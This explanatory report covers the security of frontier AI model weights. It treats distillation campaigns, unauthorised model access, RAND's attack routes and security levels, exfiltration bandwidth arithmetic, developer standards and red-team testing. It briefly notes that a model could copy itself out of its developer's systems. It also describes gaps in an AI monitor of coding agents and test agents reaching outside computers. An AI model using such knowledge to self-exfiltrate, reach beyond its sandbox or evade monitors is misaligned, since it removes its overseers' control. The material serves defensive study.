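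A distilled model has its own weights, so a test of Claude can't show how dangerous the new model is. Its makers also decide what it will refuse. Anthropic argued that its safeguards were unlikely to survive distillation. This is plausible because the filters stay on Anthropic's machines and the new model's makers can leave Claude's refusals out of the training data. But the campaigns Anthropic described targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and it did not report any attempt to collect knowledge about biological weapons. The more direct worry is that better coding and tool use would also make a model better at hacking.

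Closing accounts was only partly effective because the developers bought access from resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The owner has a better chance of noticing distillation while it is happening than weight theft, because copying even some of a model's abilities takes a long series of requests. Anthropic found MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once, and can then use the model without sending the owner any requests.

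### Using a model without taking it

In April 2026 a small group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and offered it to only about 40 companies because it was so good at hacking. Arab News reports in *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that members of a private online forum got access the same day and then used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that access, and information from an earlier leak at another company, to guess where the model was.

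Neither report suggests that the group obtained the weights, although that headline uses the word "leaked". Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems, and The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access went further. If that is right, this was unauthorised use, and the group could query the model only while Anthropic's or a partner's machines processed its requests.

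An intruder of this kind faces whatever safeguards apply to the entry point he uses, which may be weaker than those for ordinary customers. For example, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for some contractor chats until that same month, although no report connects those chats with the Mythos group.

Anthropic could have shut the group out as soon as it learned of them. But the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the announcement. David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence, and access alone would not have given China the weights.

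### Taking the plans

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The pages described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but the department's description does not mention model weights.

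Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He would still have had to train a model on it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals finished weights avoids this expense. But stolen plans can help a company train many future models, so over several years they could be worth more than one set of weights.

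Plans are also much easier to carry than weights. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about six megabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. RAND notes that an engineer could even memorize a model's architecture (the design of its structure) and leave the building with it.

Prosecuting Ding could not erase what anyone had learned from the files. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence was too weak to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day short of 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s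 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, almost three years after he downloaded the files, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### Who might steal weights

RAND divides attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and skill. The motives in the last column below are inferred from the kinds of attackers in each class, because RAND does not sort attacks by motive.

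| Class | Who carries out the attack | Likely reasons to want weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Amateur | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack targets at random | Curiosity or reputation |
| 2. Professional but opportunistic | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making a moderate effort | A quick sale or a ransom |
| 3. Organised crime and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Money, revenge, a commercial advantage or unfiltered help with an attack |
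| 4. Standard state operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can run over 100 such operations a year | Spying, hacking or helping their country's own developers |
| 5. Top-priority state operations | The most capable states, on the few targets they care about most | A military or strategic advantage |

Each class has all the abilities of the classes before it. The classes describe operations, so a routine operation and a maximum-effort one by the same intelligence agency may fall into different classes.

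Ding belongs in the third class, because he was an employee with access to what he took. The Mythos group is harder to place, because there is no sign that its few members, who belonged to an online forum, had much money, but one of them had a contractor's access. RAND acknowledges that its scale is a simplification that combines several things, including money, skill and existing access. A developer that worries only about well-funded attackers could overlook a small group with one helpful insider.

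### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 routes an attacker could take, in nine categories:

| Category | Routes | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using flaws in software to make a machine obey the attacker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtaining or misusing passwords and other proof of identity |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that decides who may see what |
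| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy, a wrong setting or a less secure way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking AI software, or copying a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines with no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from entering an office to military seizure of a building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through suppliers, or the products and code they provide |
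| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, pressuring or planting people |

Attackers have used most of these routes, though usually to steal something other than AI models. The thieves who took customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor. In another of RAND's examples, somebody stole a government employee's laptop that held personal records of 17.5 million American veterans and serving military personnel, a theft that securing the main database would not have prevented.

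RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. An attacker often needs only one route, or a short chain of them, while the developer has to consider all 38 routes.

RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed with each route. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would require other routes too. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a complete theft is likely.

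Eight of the routes scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for the state operations in the last two. A company that prepares only for criminals might not protect against these eight at all. The experts agreed less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, and they were very unsure about the AI-specific routes. They generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk.

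The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024. Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns suggests that at least one of the AI-specific routes has become common since then, although distillation doesn't give the attacker the weights.

### How much harm a theft would do

One reason to worry less about theft is that models go out of date quickly. If effective compute at the frontier keeps growing at anything like Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold a year, a model stolen today will be far behind the best models a year from now.

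This argument is good for commercial harm, because a company that sold access to a stolen model would soon have an old product. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a pathogen doesn't become harder to make when somebody releases a better model. Hacking falls in between, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair flaws, but many organisations are slow to install the repairs.

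A better version of the argument compares the stolen model with what anyone can download for free. Once an openly released model can give the same dangerous help, the theft adds little further harm, even though the owner never regains control of the stolen copy. Nobody knows how long open models would take to catch up. It could be a few months if developers keep releasing the weights of very capable models, or many years if they hold back the most dangerous abilities. In the meantime, the thief could use the stolen model to help train better ones, and would keep that advantage after the open models caught up.

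The cost of running a large model is a weaker reason for comfort. RAND estimated in 2024 that producing a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent. At that price, an attack using 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt in its larger simulations, would cost less than $500.

That estimate may be too low for a thief running a newer model, who would also need enough hardware to hold it. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This would stop many amateurs but would hardly hinder a state or a large criminal group, the attackers most able to steal the weights. An amateur who found leaked weights online might be unable to run them, but could use the model if somebody else ran it as a service.

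For some threats, jailbreaks probably matter more than theft. Somebody with an undergraduate science degree who wants help with a known biological weapon doesn't need his own copy of a model to get answers. Opening an account and copying a working jailbreak from the internet is much easier than stealing the model and finding hardware to run it. Thousands of people could also use the same jailbreak.

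Whether a stolen model is worse than a jailbreak depends on how long each problem lasts and on what the thief does with the copy. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak for half a month before the developer blocks it, they get 500 person-months of unfiltered use. A secret group of five with stolen weights would get only 120 person-months in two years. If the group published the weights and 1,000 people used them for those two years, the total would be 24,000. These numbers are invented, and the totals weight a novice's use the same as a trained biologist's, although the biologist could do far more with the same help. But they show why a public leak can be much worse than a jailbreak even when a secret theft by a small group is not.

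In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry that fit this reasoning. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it calls for safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably, and suggests precautions against theft by opportunists. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon, it recommends stronger protection against both jailbreaks and theft, and says that protection against theft would probably have to be roughly at the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Such a team is more likely to be able to steal and run a model, and would gain more from using it unmonitored for years.

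## Defences against the theft of model weights

A developer cannot protect its weights equally well against every attacker, so it has to decide which attackers to try to stop. RAND defines five classes of attack and a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attacks of its own class and any weaker ones.

### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main measures it adds |
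| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access only for relevant staff, a log of who opened the weights, a second proof of identity at login, software updates within about two weeks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; stronger encryption; physical security keys; searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central stores; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them; approval by two people; decoys; an insider-threat programme |
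| SL4 | Most routine operations by capable states | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption during use; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; very few permitted suppliers; personal protection for key staff |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels before it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The most capable states can exploit software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered, so a developer must expect some layers to fail. An attacker with an even chance of defeating each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. These odds apply only if the layers are independent, so eight layers that one administrator's password can open count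 as one.

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, and wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

RAND intended the measures as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for certifying companies. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL2 therefore has a fairly settled meaning, unlike a claim to have reached SL4.

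### How the chief defences work

Suppose Heron's developer wants to reach SL3. It first has to find every copy of the weights, because it can't guard a copy it has forgotten. Researchers may have copied Heron to another server for an experiment and left it there. Re-testing adds another set of weights to protect, the version without trained refusals, which a thief could misuse without further work. At SL3 the developer keeps all copies of both versions in a few central stores, and staff can't make their own copies.

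RAND's SL3 measures limit how many people have access to the weights: at most 100 may run their own code on them through a system that restricts what comes out, at most 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Some experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Most researchers need to use the weights but don't need to see them. The developer can give researchers an interface that takes in a prompt and returns only the model's answer. This interface has to be designed carefully because, as RAND points out, if a function returns even one weight at a time, a thief can call it repeatedly until he has them all.

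Requiring two people to approve a request makes theft harder for a lone insider, who must recruit or deceive a colleague, and for a hacker, who must take over two accounts. RAND requires two approvals for any change to sensitive code, and approval by several people, including a senior executive, for each authorised copy of the full weights. The rule fails if colleagues approve requests without reading them or the software has an override that skips approval.

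Time-limited access means that nobody has standing permission to reach the weights. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described a system in which an employee would give a reason, get approval, confirm the request with a physical security device, and receive only the permissions needed, for a limited time. A hacker who steals that employee's password can't use it to reach the weights if the permission has expired. But a hacker who controls the employee's laptop can wait for the next grant, so time limits need to be combined with monitoring.

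Ordinary encryption protects weights on a stolen disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer could copy them from its memory. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip. A separate server releases the key only after the chip proves that it is running approved software, so an intruder who has altered the software doesn't get the key. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. It doesn't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that exposes them, and the developer has to trust the company that made the chip.

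Checks on software suppliers matter because strangers wrote much of the code a developer runs. In 2024 somebody discovered a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a common Linux tool for logging in to other computers. The volunteer who maintained the affected project had included it without knowing. Anthropic planned to keep a list of all its software, scan outside packages before downloading them, record where each one came from, and let only approved programs run on staff computers. Such checks are good at catching known flaws and later tampering, but they are much less likely to catch a flaw that a trusted supplier has hidden on purpose, which is why RAND restricts suppliers so severely at SL5.

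Anthropic also planned to set out fake model weights as decoys. Nobody has an honest reason to open them, so an alarm from a decoy is much more likely to be real than an alarm about unusual network traffic. An insider who knows where the real weights are will avoid the decoys.

A developer needs to monitor how insiders use their access. RAND's SL3 includes automatic searches for unusual activity, manual checks of a sample of sensitive actions, and a way for staff to report concerns. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Choosing loyal staff is not enough, because a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can pretend to represent a cause that an employee already supports, such as slowing down AI or making the company more open. The employee may then hand over the weights believing he is doing good.

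### The arithmetic of an outgoing-data limit

Model weights are very large compared with the text a model produces, and a developer can use this difference against a thief. If Heron has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, a complete copy is 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. The time needed to send it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

at 100 megabytes a second: 10¹² / 10⁸ = 10,000 seconds, or just under 2.8 hours

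at 1 megabyte a second: 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The lower limit gives the developer a hundred times as long to notice the theft and cut the connection. It is useful only if the developer detects the theft before all the weights have been sent, which takes 12 days at this limit. To make the theft last a year, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes a second.

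RAND gives an example of a much stricter limit for a research server, 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying out Heron's weights at that speed would take about 285 years. But a thief might not need all of the data. Models often work fairly well with only four bits (half a byte) for each weight, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities in some models. Stealing a quarter of the weights at four bits each would cut the data to an eighth and the time to about 36 years. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole.

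A developer that gives each researcher a data allowance also needs a limit on the total, because individual allowances can add up to a large amount. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte of weights. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two and a half months if an eighth of the data were enough. RAND's example of a total limit is less than 1% of the weights' size a year, whereas 50 full allowances would come to 60% of a terabyte.

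The experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Both views can be right, depending on the size of the service. Suppose the machines running one copy of Heron send customers 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 40 kilobytes a second, and with a limit at that level, stealing the weights would take 289 days. But if the developer runs a thousand copies, the machines together send 40 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of those connections at once would have the weights in about seven hours.

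To steal the weights over a network with a traffic limit, an attacker would have to crowd out or imitate a great deal of customer traffic, which a monitoring system should notice. The limit also has to be in hardware to stop a skilled intruder, because somebody who controls the server's software can switch off a limit in that software. RAND asks for a hardware limit at SL4. It also bans personal devices near the machines at that level, because a limit on network traffic can't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

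### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

The stronger safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The security half of the standard required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal weights. Anthropic counted these attackers as in scope:

- politically motivated hackers and criminal groups
- terrorist organisations
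- corporate spies
- its own employees, with exceptions
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by using a new kind of attack or recruiting an employee, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic argued that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

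Since October 2024, the policy has focused more on the result Anthropic wanted than on exact measures. It required the company to map likely threats, control access, check its software and hardware, and monitor for intruders. Anthropic also had to show that its partners' systems met the same criteria. It expected this work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Its longer list of planned controls, including the two approvals and the fake weights, was not binding, although Anthropic said many of them were already in place.

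On 14 May 2025, shortly before it first applied the standard, Anthropic widened the exception for employees. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the people best placed to steal the weights.

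Anthropic gave a reason for each danger the standard addressed. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the risk. For models that can do AI research, it worried about sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

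The first argument is reasonable if an employee keeps the stolen copy secret or sells it to one buyer. It is much weaker if the employee posts the weights online, because a public leak can be much worse than a jailbreak. The number of possible thieves affects how likely a leak is but has little bearing on how much harm it would do.

The second argument is open to doubt because the theft of a research model creates its own danger. Google recommends stronger security for such models because a thief could use one to build more powerful models, which could have long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI.

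Given the timing, Anthropic may have narrowed the standard because it could not yet meet the wider one. Its explanation was about the threats and did not mention its readiness. It still promised robust controls against basic insider risk and said it would keep improving its protection against the other threats. But ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which makes insiders a central concern.

### Google's recommended levels

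Google takes its security levels from RAND and adopts their goals, but does not commit to RAND's specific measures. It also adds its own level, 2+, which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, an insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response.

The two companies divide up dangerous abilities differently, so this comparison of Anthropic's 2025 policy and Google's 2026 framework is approximate:

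| Ability of the model | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people with limited skills or resources to cause mass harm with biological or similar weapons | ASL-3 | Level 2+ |
| Giving major help with cyberattacks | No fixed level | Level 2+ |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | No fixed level | Level 2+ |
| Replacing an entry-level researcher (Anthropic) or substantially speeding up AI progress (Google) | ASL-3 | Level 3 |
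| Dramatically speeding up AI progress (Anthropic) or replacing any AI research team (Google) | At least ASL-4, meant to stop states | Level 4 |

Google accepts that stolen weights could be highly damaging for biological weapons risk. It settles for 2+ because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This reasoning has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument about insiders, since a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them or pass them on. For cyberattacks, Google concedes that states might want the model, but expects automated defences and other adaptation to limit the damage. It judges that the benefits of higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

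Google describes these as minimum levels for the whole industry and says its own security may often be higher. It also says the levels will do little good unless every frontier developer adopts them. That is largely true if a thief can take an equally capable model from a less careful company. Yet Google may accept security below the recommended level for a model if that security at least matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used that exception, they could all stay below that level.

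### Where the laboratories stand

Developers do not publish enough detail for outsiders to assign them a level. In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that some others were still much lower. Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, a group working on the highest level, so she has contact with people who do this work. But she presented this as her own estimate and did not name the companies or explain how she had judged them.

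She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. A company that allows this has not met SL2. The Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is close to Thiergart's estimate. Neither estimate rests on public evidence. Together they make it likely that the leading companies were around SL2 or SL3, and give no good reason to think that any of them could keep out a determined state.

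The defences a level requires can also change even if the company itself does not. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, and its list of measures reflects what those attackers could do in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Thiergart mentioned that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. If a criminal group can use a model to find such flaws, the measures that were enough for SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop it.

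The model could also become an insider. Thiergart argued that security teams should treat advanced AI systems as a new kind of insider that can work at a scale no employee could match. Google notes that protecting weights also guards against a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, though RAND did not design its security levels for that case. Limits on outgoing data would still help, because a model would take as long as a human thief to send a terabyte through the same connection.

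### Work towards SL4 and SL5, and what it costs

The SL5 Task Force aims to give American laboratories the option of using SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to have this option ready within three years and said the group had around 40 people. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the number at over 50, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The task force is working on a technical plan and a standard. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, from the newsletter multipliercg, reports that the task force has been building prototypes and that another group, Intelligence Security Lab, is working on highly secure computing clusters. This work is progress in preparing for SL5, but it does not show that any laboratory has reached it.

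Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched the "moonshot R&D projects" in its safety roadmap and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The announcement did not describe the projects, so it does not show how much closer they have brought the company to SL4.

Some of the necessary technology is still missing. RAND recommended developing a sealed device that would hold the weights and allow only the operations an AI model needs. Without something like it, a developer can store a model at SL5 but will struggle to offer it to customers, because the safest storage has no connection through which they could use it. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model could answer outside requests at all under SL5.

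These defences would also hinder the people who build the models. Many research tools, including popular ones for finding faults and for studying how a model works, need full access to the weights, which RAND's rules forbid from SL3 upwards. A developer would have to rebuild these tools or move the work to an isolated room, which would slow some safety research as well as other work. At SL5, engineers could not plug in an outside device to repair an urgent fault on the isolated network.

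Thiergart thought that the usual American methods for protecting secrets would not suit the industry. Security clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also thought that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She wanted the government to encourage companies to accept the remaining costs, for example by offering cheaper electricity to those that reach a given level of security.

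*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that protecting weights will be less disruptive than protecting research ideas. A developer can put weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are in documents, conversations and people's heads, so guarding them means restricting much more of everyday work. A company could therefore choose SL4 for its weights and a level comparable to SL2 for its ideas. Its researchers could still talk freely to one another, but very few of them would have access to the weights. The company would still be exposed to thieves who want to build their own models, but a thief who wanted to run Heron itself would face the SL4 defences.

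Even this partial approach has to start early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the top two levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, and warn that some measures may be impossible without government help. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. If a re-test next month shows that Heron needs protection against states, its developer can tighten its filters within days but can't build a new data centre that quickly.

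## How the defences are tested, and what a passed test shows

A developer can adopt every measure on RAND's list for SL3 and still have its weights stolen, because employees approve each other's requests without reading them or an old server holds a forgotten copy. Security teams look for such failures with four kinds of test. A company could truthfully call any of them "independent security testing", but passing each one shows something different.

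### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the testers do | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of controls | Compare the company's rules and equipment with a list | The company has the control | Whether anyone uses it |
| Sample check | Examine some of the occasions when the control should have worked | It worked on those occasions | Rare lapses, and anything that bypassed the records |
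| Penetration test | Try to break into one system | These testers found no way in during the time they had | Routes through other systems, staff or suppliers |
| Red-team exercise | Pursue the weights by any agreed route, including staff and suppliers | This team failed to get the weights | Better attackers, and routes that the rules excluded |

One rule is that two people must approve any access to Heron's weights. An auditor reads the rule and confirms that the company has installed the approval software. For a sample check, the auditor might pick 40 of last year's 1,000 approvals and look for a second name on each. If 20 of the 1,000 had no second name, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them about 44% of the time. A penetration tester attacks the approval software. A red team might instead look for a copy of Heron that the software doesn't protect.

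An audit is broader than a red-team test, though not always more useful. It can cover a hundred controls in a few weeks, while a red team tries only a few of the 38 attack routes RAND identified. If the red team fails, the developer may not know which control stopped it, or whether the others work at all.

Certificates mostly come from audits and sample checks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's account of how it met its ASL-3 standard, lists four, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor checks how a company's controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. Both are good evidence of an orderly security programme, but neither requires anyone to try to steal a model.

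### What a sound exercise looks like

Heron's developer first needs a goal that the red team can reach without taking the real weights. It can create a file of random numbers, the same size as the weights and protected in the same way, and ask the team to move it to an outside machine. The developer should also record how much of the file got out, because a thief may need only part of a model.

Next it decides which attacker the team represents, and sets the team's budget, size, time limit and any starting access. RAND's classes of attack are a convenient guide. Three people working for two weeks can't represent a criminal group willing to spend a year.

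The scope of a test covers the systems, buildings, staff and suppliers that the team may approach. Suppliers have to agree beforehand, and some will refuse. The developer should state any exclusions next to the result, since a real thief won't respect them. Testers may not threaten an employee's family or bribe someone to commit a crime, so a volunteer has to play the corrupt employee. This shows how much a corrupt employee could take, but not how easily a foreign agency could recruit one.

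The exercise also needs safety limits. A few senior staff should know about it and be able to stop it at any moment, and the team should have written rules about customer data and services that must keep running. If a red team uses AI agents and relies on one barrier to contain them, a single mistake can let them reach outside systems. This happened in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a wrong setting let the company's models reach strangers' computers.

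If the team can't get in within an agreed time, the developer should give it a foothold inside and let it continue. Otherwise a strong outer defence would leave everything behind it untested, and the developer wouldn't learn what would happen if that defence failed.

The developer should separately time how long its staff take to notice the team and how long they then take to stop it. These times can be very different. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models beyond their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos Preview for about two of them.

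Nobody took any weights in that incident. But with outgoing data limited to one megabyte a second, a thief needs 11.6 days to copy a terabyte. A 90-minute response would save the weights if the alarm came on the first day, but by the third week the thief would already have a full copy.

Finally, the developer fixes the weaknesses the team found and has the team try again. The second attempt should include the original route and similar ones, because a narrow fix may block only what the testers did. A different team should run the next full exercise, since people tend to look where they have looked before.

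### What 20 failed attempts show

Suppose red teams have tried 20 times to take Heron's weights and failed every time. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, and no attempt affected another, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The record is still compatible with about 14% of theft attempts succeeding. At that rate, there would be a 53% chance that at least one of five more attempts would succeed.

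A developer can lower the bound only by running many more attempts:

| Failed attempts in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Time needed at four attempts a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 15 months |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | 75 years |

Developers can never use a count of failed attempts to show that the risk of theft is very low, because none will keep the same defences for five years, let alone 75.

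The 14% is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. A developer also knows how its defences work. For example, if hardware limits outgoing data so tightly that copying the model out would take decades, the developer has a good reason for confidence that doesn't depend on the number of failed attempts. But it needs to test that the limit covers every connection.

Real attempts also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If five teams each tried four versions of the same idea, the 20 failures may provide little more evidence than five would, and the bound rises to 45%. The formula also applies only to comparable attackers. Twenty failures by a hired team provide almost no evidence of how well the defences would hold against an intelligence agency with a hundred times the budget and software flaws that nobody else knows about. A single success is much easier to interpret,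 because it proves that a route to the weights exists.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to develop plans for auditing its security programme and to share the findings with management. Anthropic expected these plans to include an outside check of its threat models, a sample check of whether its controls worked, and "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by well-known red-teamers. "Periodic" sets no interval, so testing could take place every three months or every three years.

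The policy required managers to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year, to confirm that they were still suitable and soundly implemented. It didn't require anyone to attack the safeguards first, so managers could in principle renew their approval after only reading documents.

In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic said it intended to hire various outside red teams and penetration testers, simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, and test the physical security of its buildings. Seven months later, it excluded employees with access to the weights from the attackers that its ASL-3 standard had to stop. A red team posing as such an employee could therefore succeed in its attack, and Anthropic would still comply with the standard.

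The 2026 policy requires each Risk Report to describe Anthropic's security measures and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes from the practices described in the previous report. This should reveal any control it has dropped, but the policy sets no date for testing whether the remaining controls would stop a thief.

The three-month interval in Anthropic's first policy was for capability tests, and neither of these later policies applies it to theft defences.

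### What it has published

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. Outside auditors had reviewed the early design and suggested important improvements, and the company had used red-team exercises to find controls it had overlooked. It said it would keep hiring penetration testers and paying people who reported flaws, and that it planned to bring in outside experts more often.

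This is a fair account of a testing programme, but it contains no results. It omits how many exercises took place, which attackers the teams represented, how close they came to the weights and how quickly staff noticed them. The company also candidly listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. This shows why an audit of controls is not enough, since a control with an exception still counts as present.

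In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described ten notable controls for its weights, again without test results. It acknowledged that defending against states and against insiders with access to the weights would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". When Anthropic narrowed the standard in 2025, it attributed the change to the nature of the threats. The later statement makes it more likely that a lack of readiness was also a reason.

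The same report does give figures for a different defence, an AI supervisor that watches the company's own coding agents for harmful actions. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle. It caught all 37 attacks in one easier set and 98% of the 46 in another. By the formula above, a supervisor that catches all 37 could still miss almost 8% of such attacks in the long run.

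Good figures for one part of a defence don't show how well the whole defence performs. For most employees, the supervisor checked at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week, and a second AI model then discarded those that looked like common false alarms. Anthropic had not included this second model in the test. A researcher read summaries of the remaining alarms, plus around 20 full transcripts a week. The supervisor could therefore catch an attack, but the second model could discard the alarm before anyone saw it.

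Later in the year, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the August Risk Report from a security point of view. The blog argued that the whole monitoring design depended on assumptions about coverage, and that real incidents had exposed the gaps.

### Why a pass expires

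A test covers only the systems a company has at the time, so its result doesn't apply to data centres built later. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security at data centres and the security of the computing platform itself to its safety roadmap, explaining that both mattered more as it built its own data centres and ran more software directly on its own machines.

Staff change too, so a red team's failure last year doesn't show whether it could deceive people who have joined since. Each new engineer with access to a sensitive system also adds an account to protect. Company growth was one reason Anthropic stopped promising, in July 2026, to show complete Risk Reports to all ordinary employees.

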